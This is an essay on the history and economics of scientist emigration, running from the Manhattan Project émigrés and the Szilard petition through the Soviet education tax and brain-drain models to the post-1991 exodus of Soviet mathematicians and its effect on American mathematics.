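The Franck Report argued mainly from the danger of an arms race. It warned that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust the United States and could ruin the chances of international control. If control was impossible, it recommended that the United States reveal the weapon as late as possible to keep its lead for longer. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

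The committee also explained why scientists who had started the project now hesitated to use the bomb. They had worked so fast because they feared that Germany would build one and use it without moral constraint. But on 16 June a panel of four scientists, including Fermi and Lawrence, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Military censors later inked out some sentences in Franck's report.

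Three of the seven committee members were émigrés: Franck, Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist who had worked in Germany. The other four were Americans, including the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

Szilard then appealed to the president directly. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard sent copies to the project's laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, with a covering letter reminding his colleagues that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*).

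Szilard softened the request to attract more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its peace terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. Most were Americans, and twenty were research assistants or junior chemists or physicists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the American doctor J. J. Nickson signed.

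The petition did not reach Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum, it passed through two officials to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who kept it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Somebody later made two lists that divided the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

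### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to have left the project on moral grounds. He came from Poland to Liverpool in April 1939 to gain experience with a particle accelerator, not as a refugee, but the German invasion cut him off from his wife, who did not survive the war. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, hoping that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one.

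In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked him, but he stayed. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. They then conceded that their file was worthless, but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

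According to an obituary note in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said that he left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark. This fits the dates, since he stayed about eight months after the dinner.

Joseph Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, doubts that conscience was the only reason Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. Britain and the United States were in dispute because French scientists on the project wanted to visit Joliot, by then a known communist. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing members who were not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat had warned readers that his own account left out personal matters. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and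 cancer*, calls the departure "far more complicated" than that account, "but no less noble." Rotblat's moral objections may well have been sincere, but if his superiors also wanted him gone, his case is weaker evidence of what conscience alone could make a scientist do.

Rotblat had also asked why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

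### Teller and Fuchs

Teller had supported Szilard's secrecy campaign in 1939, but he refused to sign the petition in 1945. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces his letter to Szilard of 2 July. Teller wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience." He did not believe that governments could outlaw any single weapon. He argued that people needed to learn that another war would be fatal, and that "actual combat-use might even be the best thing" for teaching them. He thought that scientists should press for an end to secrecy but had no special right to decide how governments used the bomb. Decades later he wrote that Szilard had been right about scientists' special responsibility, and that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo.

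After the war, both émigré and American-born scientists argued for and against building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Teller pressed for it, at first out of intellectual interest and later for geopolitical reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In October 1949 a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by the American-born physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build it. Fermi was among those who opposed the weapon.

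Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis for Britain, tried to end the Western monopoly on the bomb by giving its secrets to the Soviet Union. According to The National Archives in London, he volunteered his services in 1942 and passed on information, including detailed material about the bomb, until 1949. He joined Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. A CIA review of Greenspan's biography of Fuchs describes how eight months of British internment as an enemy alien in 1940 hardened his communism.

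History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by six months to two years, and considers this insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. Soviet scientists acknowledged that stolen information had saved them from false trails, but they still had to solve many problems themselves. Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that decision, but says it definitely influenced Truman's next directive on the weapon.

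Fuchs (1950), in *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, also describes how his colleagues changed him. Most of the English people he had known before joining the project were left-wing. At Harwell, the British atomic laboratory where he worked after the war, he met others and came to admire their "deep rooted firmness." This is a rare first-hand account of an émigré scientist coming to respect his host country's values, but he dictated it to an interrogator and had good reason to flatter the British.

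### From the manifesto to Pugwash

In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Physics Today's *Russell Einstein manifesto* lists the other nine signatories, including Rotblat, Born and Joliot. The eleven signatories called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how Russell organised the meeting with Rotblat, Joliot and two other physicists based in Britain. It took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Joliot, who had rejected Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, helped to arrange the kind of meeting that Szilard had been proposing since 1945.

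Émigrés had a large part in founding Pugwash, but they could hardly have done it alone. Twenty participants signed the Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada* (1957), which called for an end to the arms race and an adequate system of control, and suggested beginning with small agreements. The signers included the émigrés Rotblat, Rabinowitch and Weisskopf, as well as three Soviet scientists, three from Japan and one from China. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* credits Russell with making the movement possible.

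After attending the Pugwash conference, Szilard wrote in *Leo Szilard* that he had feared the Russians would merely repeat their government's public positions, which would have forced the Americans to do the same. He learned more from private conversations than from the formal sessions. The conferences continued, and Chinese and Western AI scientists now hold similar dialogues. Kraft and Sachse cite historians who trace ideas behind the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to Pugwash, but add that scholars still know little about how the organisation worked.

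### Fear, scientific norms and position

Fear of Nazi Germany explains most of what the refugees did before 1945. If German physicists might build a bomb, it made sense to keep results from them and to build one first. Fear also explains why Rotblat and the Chicago petitioners changed their minds once the German threat had gone. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail. But fear of Germany does not explain why Szilard and Teller disagreed in July 1945, since both had fled the Nazis and knew that Germany had lost, or why Born and Meitner refused to help at all.

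The norms of European science explain why physicists resisted Szilard's campaign for secrecy better than they explain the campaign itself. Fermi and Joliot wanted to publish because they believed that science depended on openness, and the British physicists who rejected Szilard's plan in 1935 held a similar belief. Szilard was asking colleagues to break a norm that scientists in Europe and America shared, rather than bringing a stricter one with him. The same norms explain Pugwash more easily, because its founders relied on the idea that scientists could talk across borders when governments could not. But a belief in openness did not always go with restraint. Teller also wanted to end secrecy, and thought that using the bomb might help.

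Where scientists worked in the project helps explain who objected in 1945, and when. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its urgent work by then, while Los Alamos was preparing to test the bomb. Chicago scientists, émigré and American alike, therefore had more time to discuss its use. This would explain why so many Americans joined the appeals, but not why Franck and Szilard took the lead. Position also gave Breit influence over journal editors that Szilard lacked, and gave Fuchs access to the secrets he passed on.

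The Chicago appeals do not show whether émigrés were more inclined to restraint than their colleagues. Émigrés were three of the seven members of Franck's committee but only a few of the 70 people who signed the petition. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many émigrés worked in Chicago and how many of them declined to sign.

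## 1949 to 1989: closed borders and the theory of brain drain

Nazi Germany robbed its dismissed scholars but let most of them leave. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union and its allies instead used permits, punishments and eventually a wall to keep skilled people at home. Legal emigration from these countries was mostly limited to people joining relatives abroad and to some ethnic minorities. Their governments said they were preventing a brain drain, while Western governments called the restrictions a violation of human rights. Over the same decades, economists tried to work out what a country loses when its graduates are free to leave.

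### Permission to leave the Soviet Union

Soviet citizens could emigrate only if the state gave them an exit visa. Jews had a better chance than most because they could apply to join relatives in Israel, and almost 29,000 left in 1972. People whose applications failed became known as refuseniks. Officials often refused applicants on the grounds that they knew state secrets, which could apply to anyone who had worked at a closed institute or served in the army.

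Applying to emigrate was itself a risk. The Wende Museum's *Chapter 19*, an activist's history of the refuseniks, quotes an appeal by refuseniks in Kiev who wrote that most of them had lost their jobs. Anyone out of work could then face prosecution for "parasitism". Benjamin Levich, an electrochemist and corresponding member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, applied in 1972 and did not get out until 1978. In Moscow, physicists who had lost their laboratories held a regular seminar in private flats.

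The Soviet Union thus kept many scientists in the country but lost much of the work they could have done. According to the Wende Museum history, the refuseniks' treatment served as a warning to others. A state may well accept losing the work of 100 dismissed applicants if their dismissal frightens 500 colleagues out of applying.

The same fear makes official statistics hard to use. The Soviet mission to the United Nations said that 99.5 percent of those who applied to leave for Israel in 1972 received visas, according to *Soviet Union Defends Education Tax*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. Even if accurate, this figure leaves out everyone who was too afraid to apply.

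### The education tax of 1972

On 3 August 1972 the Soviet leadership began requiring emigrants with a higher education to repay the state for it before they left. JTA's *Soviet Impose Stiff Costs* listed the charges that month as 4,500 rubles for a graduate of a humanities institute, 7,700 for a polytechnic graduate, 12,200 for a university graduate and 19,400 for a professor. Other accounts give slightly different figures, probably because the government did not publish the scale for months. Graduates typically earned 120 to 150 rubles a month, according to Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?*, so a university graduate owed about seven or eight years' pay. Every adult emigrant also had to pay 900 rubles to give up citizenship and obtain the visa.

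A Soviet official told Time, "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel." Opponents of the tax on educated emigrants replied that graduates had already worked for three years wherever the state sent them. Vladimir Mash, a Moscow economist, calculated that emigrants left behind property and pension rights worth more than the tax.

At a Politburo meeting on 20 March 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read out how much the tax had raised, according to minutes reprinted in part in the Wende Museum history. In 1972, 912 graduates had paid 4.43 million rubles, or about 4,850 each. In the first two months of 1973, 393 had paid 1.56 million, or about 3,970 each. These averages are near the bottom of the scale. One reason may be that the state waived the charge for older emigrants and reduced it for others based on how long they had worked, as a deputy interior minister said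 in JTA's *Soviet Clarification of Head Tax Welcomed but Still Unacceptable*.

The same minister claimed that the tax affected only about 10 percent of applicants. Brezhnev's private figures are roughly consistent with this, since those 393 graduates were 12 percent of the people who left in January and February. Neither figure includes graduates who stayed because they could not pay.

By then the tax was damaging Brezhnev's plans for a trade agreement with the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted to withhold normal trade terms from communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson formally introduced the measure on 16 March 1973 on behalf of 77 senators. The Politburo met four days later, and Brezhnev asked why the country needed "this million" from the tax. He preferred to tell officials in person to stop collecting the tax, rather than repeal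 it or put the instruction in writing. JTA's *Victor Louis Says USSR Will No Longer Implement Head Tax* reported that 44 Jews with degrees, hardly any of them leading activists, had just learned that they could leave without paying.

Brezhnev did not intend to let scientists leave freely. At the same meeting Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, complained that doctors and engineers were leaving and that even academicians were applying to go. Brezhnev agreed that the state should hold back academicians and mid-level specialists. He could give up the tax without losing much control over emigration, because officials could still refuse visas. China's exit rules of 2026 also rely on refusing permission to leave rather than charging for it.

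President Ford signed the Jackson-Vanik amendment into law on 3 January 1975, almost two years after the Soviet Union stopped collecting the tax, so the threat of the law did more to end the tax than the law itself. Its later effect on emigration is disputed. The Soviet Union rejected the trade agreement and made leaving harder, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, blamed Jackson-Vanik. The Wende Museum history attributes this instead to a separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson, which capped American credits at $300 million, leaving Moscow with little to gain from compliance. Congress passed both amendments in December 1974, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

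### East Germany and the Berlin Wall

East Germany closed its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin by underground train. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. West German officials counted some 3,400 doctors, 17,000 engineers and technicians and 750 university teachers among those who arrived from 1954 onwards. West Germany especially attracted them because they spoke its language and could work there almost at once.

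In 1957 the East German government made leaving without permission a crime. This did little to stop emigration while the route through Berlin stayed open, because the police could not arrest people who had already left. About 30,000 left in July 1961 alone. On 13 August the government began to seal off West Berlin, and in all of 1962 only about 21,000 East Germans reached the West. At least 140 people died at the Wall between 1961 and 1989.

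In *Skilled migration* (2004), a survey of the economics, Docquier and Rapoport remark that states generally cannot enforce exit barriers because they cannot force people to return once they have left. This was true of East Germany before the Wall, but few people got out after it was built. The remark applies better to scientists who travelled to conferences abroad. Eastern Bloc governments dealt with the risk that these scientists would not return by sending only people they trusted, often while their families stayed at home.

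### Qian Xuesen, held and then released

The United States also held a scientist against his will in these years. Qian Xuesen came from China to study in 1935 and became one of America's leading rocket engineers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In June 1950 the authorities withdrew his security clearance because they suspected he had been a communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. Iris Chang's biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) tells his story.

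For five years the US government had an order to deport Qian Xuesen but would not let him leave, apparently hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. He had to stay in the Los Angeles area, but unlike the Soviet refuseniks he kept his university post. In 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, an influential textbook on control systems. The United States released him in 1955, during talks in Geneva with China about Americans it was holding.

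In October 1956 China founded its first missile research institute, the Fifth Academy, with Qian in charge. He taught the engineers, most of whom had never seen a rocket, and planned what they should work on and in what order. His ability to teach and plan had not gone out of date during his confinement, although he had had no access to secret American work.

But China had other help. The Soviet Union supplied R-2 missiles, blueprints and advisers from the late 1950s until it withdrew its specialists in 1960. The first missile China built, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the R-2. Several of the leading designers had trained abroad and returned before Qian did, including Ren Xinmin from Michigan, Tu Shou'e from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Huang Weilu from London. China's first missile of its own design failed in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964.

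China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, because it had a Soviet model to copy, engineers who could learn from it and a government willing to pay. He probably made the programme faster and better organised, particularly after the Soviet advisers left, though any estimate of the years he saved would be a guess.

### What isolation cost science

Closed countries also cut researchers off from ideas. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin (2014) used data on 800,000 translated books to show that after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, translations from Western languages into the languages of the former communist countries rose fivefold, to Western levels. Translations between those countries' own languages fell by two thirds. The former satellite states caught up completely with the West, but the former Soviet republics caught up only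 partly.

The size of the jump suggests how much the old system had kept out. It better reflects what the general public had missed than what specialists had, since a Soviet physicist could often read foreign journals in English. Censorship and state control of publishing ended at about the same time as the travel restrictions, so the study cannot separate their effects.

Western researchers had missed work too, since much Soviet mathematics became easily available abroad only after 1990. Soviet mathematicians were strong in certain subfields. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that the number of authors per paper in those subfields then rose relative to the rest of mathematics. They argue that so much new knowledge had arrived at once that mathematicians needed to team up to use it.

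The best evidence that isolation lowers scientific output comes from the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research then published less in leading journals, and produced less work that attracted Nobel nominations, than those who had relied on research from home. These scientists lost access to foreign colleagues and journals without anyone emigrating, so the effect of isolation is easier to separate from the effect of emigration.

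Isolation held the Soviet Union back more in some fields than in others. The country launched the first satellite in 1957, in a field where the state spent heavily. It lagged in computing, partly because planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 range of computers, but also because of poor manufacturing and rivalry between ministries.

### "Brain drain" and Bhagwati's tax

The phrase "brain drain" first described scientists leaving a democracy, Britain, for the United States. British newspapers used it in the 1960s, and *The Brain Drain* (Commander, Kangasniemi and Winters, 2004) dates its wide use to the end of that decade. By then the debate was turning to doctors and engineers from poor countries.

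The first economists to study brain drain expected money sent home, contacts abroad and foreign inventions to make up for the loss eventually. Economists in the 1970s were more pessimistic. They pointed out that when a doctor leaves, her country loses her future taxes and the benefit of her publicly funded training, and her less skilled colleagues become less productive. Docquier and Rapoport explain that this conclusion depended on assuming that graduates were certain they could emigrate and had no further connection with home once they left.

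In 1972, the year of the Soviet education tax, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed that skilled emigrants from poor countries pay an extra income tax on what they earned abroad. *Tax Policy in the Presence of Emigration* (Bhagwati and Hamada, 1982) explains that the money would go either to the emigrant's country of origin or to developing countries as a group. Bhagwati first suggested 15 percent of income indefinitely, and later 10 percent for ten years.

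| | Soviet education tax | Bhagwati's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Graduates who want to leave | Skilled emigrants who have left |
| When | Before departure, as a lump sum | After arrival, year by year |
| What sets the amount | Type of degree, less any discounts | Income earned abroad |
| What happens to someone who cannot pay | She has to stay | She owes little, because she earns little |
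| Is leaving free? | No, and payment does not guarantee a visa | Yes |

Someone earning $20,000 a year abroad would pay $2,000 a year under the later version, or $20,000 over ten years. This total is more than the $13,542 at which JTA valued the Soviet charge for a university graduate. But the emigrant would pay it out of a foreign salary, and nobody could use the debt to stop her from leaving. Dumitru (2012), who criticizes the proposal in *Skilled Migration*, describes it as an attempt to reconcile the right to emigrate with concern for poor countries.

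The proposal never came into force. It is particularly ill-suited to refugees from authoritarian states, because they would be sending money to the government they had fled. Paying into a common fund for developing countries instead would avoid this, but would not compensate the country that trained them.

### When the chance to leave raises schooling

In the 1990s economists began to question whether emigration must leave a country with fewer educated people. Andrew Mountford (1997), and later Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport (2001), argued that some people study because a degree might get them a job abroad. Many of them never leave, and their country keeps graduates it would not otherwise have had.

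Suppose that a share *e* of each generation gets a higher education, that each graduate emigrates with probability *p*, and that nobody else emigrates. The share of graduates among the people who remain is then

(1 − *p*)*e* / (1 − *pe*).

If *e* stays at 20 percent, a 20 percent chance of emigrating reduces the graduate share to 16.7 percent. This loss worried economists in the 1970s. The country gains only if the chance of emigrating raises *e* enough to outweigh the departures.

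Docquier and Rapoport work out when it does. In their model a graduate earns *h* times as much as an unskilled worker, wages abroad are *ω* times those at home, and moving costs a fraction *k* of the foreign wage. Education is cheap for some people and expensive for others, with costs spread evenly between nothing and the whole home wage. People study if the extra earnings exceed the cost. Without emigration, the share who study is *e*₀ = *h* − 1. With it, the share becomes *e*₀ + *gp*, where *g* = *h*(*ω* − 1) − *kω* measures how strongly the prospect of a foreign job encourages people to study. A small chance of emigrating raises the graduate share at home if

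*g* > *e*₀(1 − *e*₀).

In a hypothetical country, graduates earn 20 percent more than other workers (*h* = 1.2), wages abroad are twice as high (*ω* = 2) and moving costs 45 percent of the foreign wage (*k* = 0.45). With these values, *e*₀ is 0.2 and *g* is 0.3, well above the required 0.16. The results for every 1,000 people in a generation are as follows.

| Chance that a graduate emigrates | People who study | Graduates who leave | Graduates who remain | Share of graduates among all who remain |
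|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 20% | 260 | 52 | 208 | 21.9% |
| 50% | 350 | 175 | 175 | 21.2% |
| 80% | 440 | 352 | 88 | 13.6% |

The country gains when a fifth of its graduates leave and loses badly when four-fifths do. When half leave, the result depends on whether one measures graduates' share of the remaining population, which rises, or their number, which falls by 25. Economists usually look at the share because they care about average productivity, but the number matters more for a country that needs enough specialists to staff a laboratory.

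The prospect of higher pay abroad also does not lead people to study more if they cannot afford the extra schooling, as in the poorest families, and people in rich countries have little to gain by moving. Docquier and Rapoport, in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (2012), therefore expect gains mainly in middle-income countries with fairly low emigration.

*Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* (Beine, Docquier and Rapoport, 2008) tested the idea by comparing 127 countries. More people went on to get a higher education in countries where graduates had been more likely to emigrate. The estimated effect is modest. In a country with a 5 percent share of graduates, counting those who later leave, doubling the graduate emigration rate would raise that share to about 5.3 percent after ten years and 6.1 percent in the long run.

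After subtracting the people who left, the researchers found that more countries lost than gained. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil gained a little, while many small countries in Africa and Central America lost a good deal. Because the countries that gained were so large, developing countries as a whole had a net gain. Comparisons between countries are uncertain, however, because places with good schools may produce both more graduates and more emigrants. The researchers tried to correct for this, but Docquier and Rapoport acknowledge that some of the corrections rest on debatable assumptions.

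A case from Fiji is more convincing because an outside event changed people's prospects. After a military coup in 1987, Fijians of Indian descent faced violence and discrimination, and many skilled people left. Australia and New Zealand selected immigrants partly by education. According to research by Satish Chand and Michael Clemens that Docquier and Rapoport summarise, Indo-Fijians then invested heavily in higher education, and those still in Fiji became better educated than comparable ethnic Fijians. The discrimination may also have contributed directly, since people who fear losing their property have reason to invest in skills they can take with them.

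All of these gains require education to improve a person's chances of leaving. In the Soviet Union it often reduced them, which gave Jews who hoped to emigrate a reason to avoid university. In 1972 a degree meant a large tax bill for emigrants, and a research job could lead the state to refuse permission to leave on grounds of secrecy. But a young man who avoided university faced conscription, and the state could then refuse him permission because of what he had learned in the army.

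## 1989 to 2005: scientists leave the former Soviet Union

Soviet exit controls loosened in the late 1980s and largely disappeared when the state collapsed in 1991. By then scientists had a new reason to leave, because nobody could pay them. State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Most scientists who left Germany in 1933 had lost their posts by decree, whereas those who left Russia in the 1990s had usually weighed their prospects and chosen to go. This makes selection a bigger problem in studies of the Russian emigration, since those who chose to leave may have differed from those who stayed. But few people had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, and economists have used the surprise to separate the effects of emigration from other causes.

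### How many left, and how many gave up science

Shiltsev estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 researchers emigrated permanently from Russia, more than 40 percent of them to Europe and about 30 percent to the United States. About 40 percent came from physics and related fields. The emigrants included 2,000 to 3,000 specialists in particle physics, nuclear physics, astrophysics and related technologies, equal to 5 to 7 percent of all researchers in those fields worldwide. Most made a short visit first, then took a longer fellowship and finally settled. There were about three temporary visits for every long-term move.

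These totals are rough. Shiltsev says they amount to 5 percent of Russia's researchers, which implies there were 300,000 to 400,000 researchers, but official Russian statistics counted about 800,000 in 1992. The economist Ina Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States alone in the 1990s. That is about twice what Shiltsev's figures suggest, perhaps because the census also counted engineers who did no research.

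By any of these figures, far more people gave up research than emigrated. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by 1999 Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. Many of those who left research had gone into business or other work in Russia.

Shiltsev compares the exodus with earlier migrations of researchers:

| Period | From | Mainly to | Researchers |
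|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s and 1940s | Germany, Austria and their satellites | Britain, the Americas | at least 3,000 |
| 1960s to 1980s | Britain and Canada | United States | at least 25,000 |
| 1970s and 1980s | Soviet Union | Israel | about 3,000 |
| 1990s to 2010s | Russia | United States, Europe, Asia | about 15,000 or more |

The largest of these migrations came from two democracies whose universities kept functioning, so the number of researchers who leave is a poor predictor of how badly the country of origin will suffer. Russia lost its researchers at the same time as it lost the money to train and pay their successors.

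Some researchers also moved to Russia. In 2000, the worst year between 1998 and 2018, 21.4 of every 1,000 publishing researchers left Russia and 12.7 arrived, a net loss of 8.7. The outflow had slowed considerably by the mid-2010s, but the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set off a new one.

Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* followed more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in leading Soviet journals. Those who emigrated were younger, more often men, and more productive than those who stayed.

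The loss from this selection can be estimated for mathematics. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 (8.6 percent) emigrated. Those who left had published about 15.6 papers each from 1978 to 1991, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed. The emigrants had therefore written about 15 percent of the papers from that period.

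The émigrés' work also accounts for about a third of the citations to those papers, but this probably overstates their importance. The figure includes only citations made after 2000, when mathematicians in the West already knew the émigrés better than the colleagues who had stayed. The study also counted people as émigrés only if they were still publishing after 1992, so it missed emigrants who gave up mathematics.

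### American mathematicians with Soviet rivals

Borjas and Doran studied how the 336 émigrés who settled in the United States affected mathematicians already working there. Soviet mathematics had developed largely on its own. In 1936 the authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. His colleagues then published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. Over the decades, Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

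After 1992, Americans who worked on integral equations gained many Soviet colleagues and rivals, while American statisticians gained few. Because neither group had chosen its field with this in mind, Borjas and Doran could compare mathematicians who were heavily exposed to the Soviet arrivals with others who were not.

They measured exposure by how closely the spread of an American's earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet spread. One of their three measures is

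*D* = 1 − ½ Σ |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|,

where *a*ⱼ is the share of the American's papers in field *j* and *s*ⱼ is the share of Soviet papers in that field. Suppose there were only two fields, and Soviet papers split 70 to 30 between them. An American with the same split would score 1. An American with a 20 to 80 split would score 0.5, because the shares differ by 0.5 in each field and half of their sum is 0.5.

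Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 American mathematicians from 1978 to 2008 and compared each person's output before and after 1992. They controlled for career stage, lasting differences between individuals and changes that affected everyone in a given year. Output fell most among people whose work resembled Soviet mathematics. One measure of resemblance was the correlation between how an American's papers and Soviet papers were distributed across fields. Borjas and Doran estimated that someone with a perfect correlation published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone with no correlation, a loss equal to about a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American mathematician published in those years.

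Few Americans lost that much, because a perfect match is an extreme case. Among the ten Americans who had published most before 1990, the highest correlation was 0.63. Americans who supervised doctoral students averaged a correlation of about 0.09, which corresponds to an estimated loss of 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

Borjas and Doran used publication records from before 1992 to predict how much each group of American mathematicians would publish from 1992 to 1999. The shortfall was concentrated among the quarter whose work overlapped most with Soviet research.

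| Papers per year, 1992 to 1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

Total mathematical output in the United States was slightly below the forecast. It was slightly above a second forecast, which ran to 2008, of what output would have been without the émigrés. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The United States therefore produced about as much mathematics as before, though different people wrote some of it.

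Soviet-style fields might have declined after the Cold War for other reasons, such as a loss of funding. Borjas and Doran checked this by letting every field rise or fall independently each year and found a similar effect.

They attribute much of the result to a nearly fixed number of posts. The number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, and at the leading departments it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired the university's mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American mathematics, but all of them refused.

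Experienced Soviet émigrés competed with young Americans for the same jobs. In 1991 unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent, which the American Mathematical Society blamed partly on highly qualified immigrants. Young Americans whose fields overlapped with Soviet research were especially likely to move to another university, often a weaker one, or to stop publishing.

Mathematicians also competed for space in journals, which they could lose to émigrés in other countries. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in 26 countries. Israel took in 122 émigrés, equal to 12 percent of its existing mathematicians, while Japan received seven and China none. Losses tended to be larger in countries that received more accomplished émigrés relative to their size. They were also larger where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners, so an American could lose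 space in a journal to someone still in Moscow. With so few countries, this result is less certain than the American one. Their later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, adds that scientists also compete for readers' attention.

### What the émigrés taught their new colleagues

American mathematicians learned from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, for help. Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share going to papers written before the Soviet collapse also rose, to about 40 percent above its earlier trend.

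Soviet work became easier to obtain at the same time, so this increase alone does not show that emigration spread it. *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli 2015) isolated the effect of the move by matching Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who did not. American citations to the émigrés' old papers rose after the move relative to the matched papers. Ganguli also found that citations to Soviet work rose in the American cities and fields where émigrés were arriving, in the years when more of them came.

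The effect came mainly from papers that other scientists had cited heavily before the collapse, and it was stronger for papers that Americans could already read in translation or in international journals. The émigrés' tacit knowledge was probably useful because they knew which papers mattered and could explain them face to face. Citations show that Americans used this work, but not whether it made them more productive.

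### Why the mathematicians lost and the chemists' fields grew

These losses seem to contradict the evidence that US patenting grew in the fields of the chemists who fled Nazi Germany. The results differ partly because the economists counted different people. Borjas and Doran measured people who were already publishing before 1990, whereas the growth in chemistry came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields. The chemistry study found no gain for established researchers, and Borjas and Doran found a loss.

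The rest of the difference probably comes from how easily each field could grow. The US Patent Office has no quota for chemistry patents, and chemical companies could hire more inventors when a field looked profitable. Mathematics departments had few new posts in the 1990s, and journals had limited space. Also, only 26 dismissed chemists worked in the United States, while 336 Soviet mathematicians arrived, most of them within a few years.

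Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. If they are right, a host country gains most from foreign researchers when it can create jobs and buy equipment for them. AI companies can usually add staff faster than universities, but their researchers also compete for computing time, so newcomers could still crowd out some colleagues.

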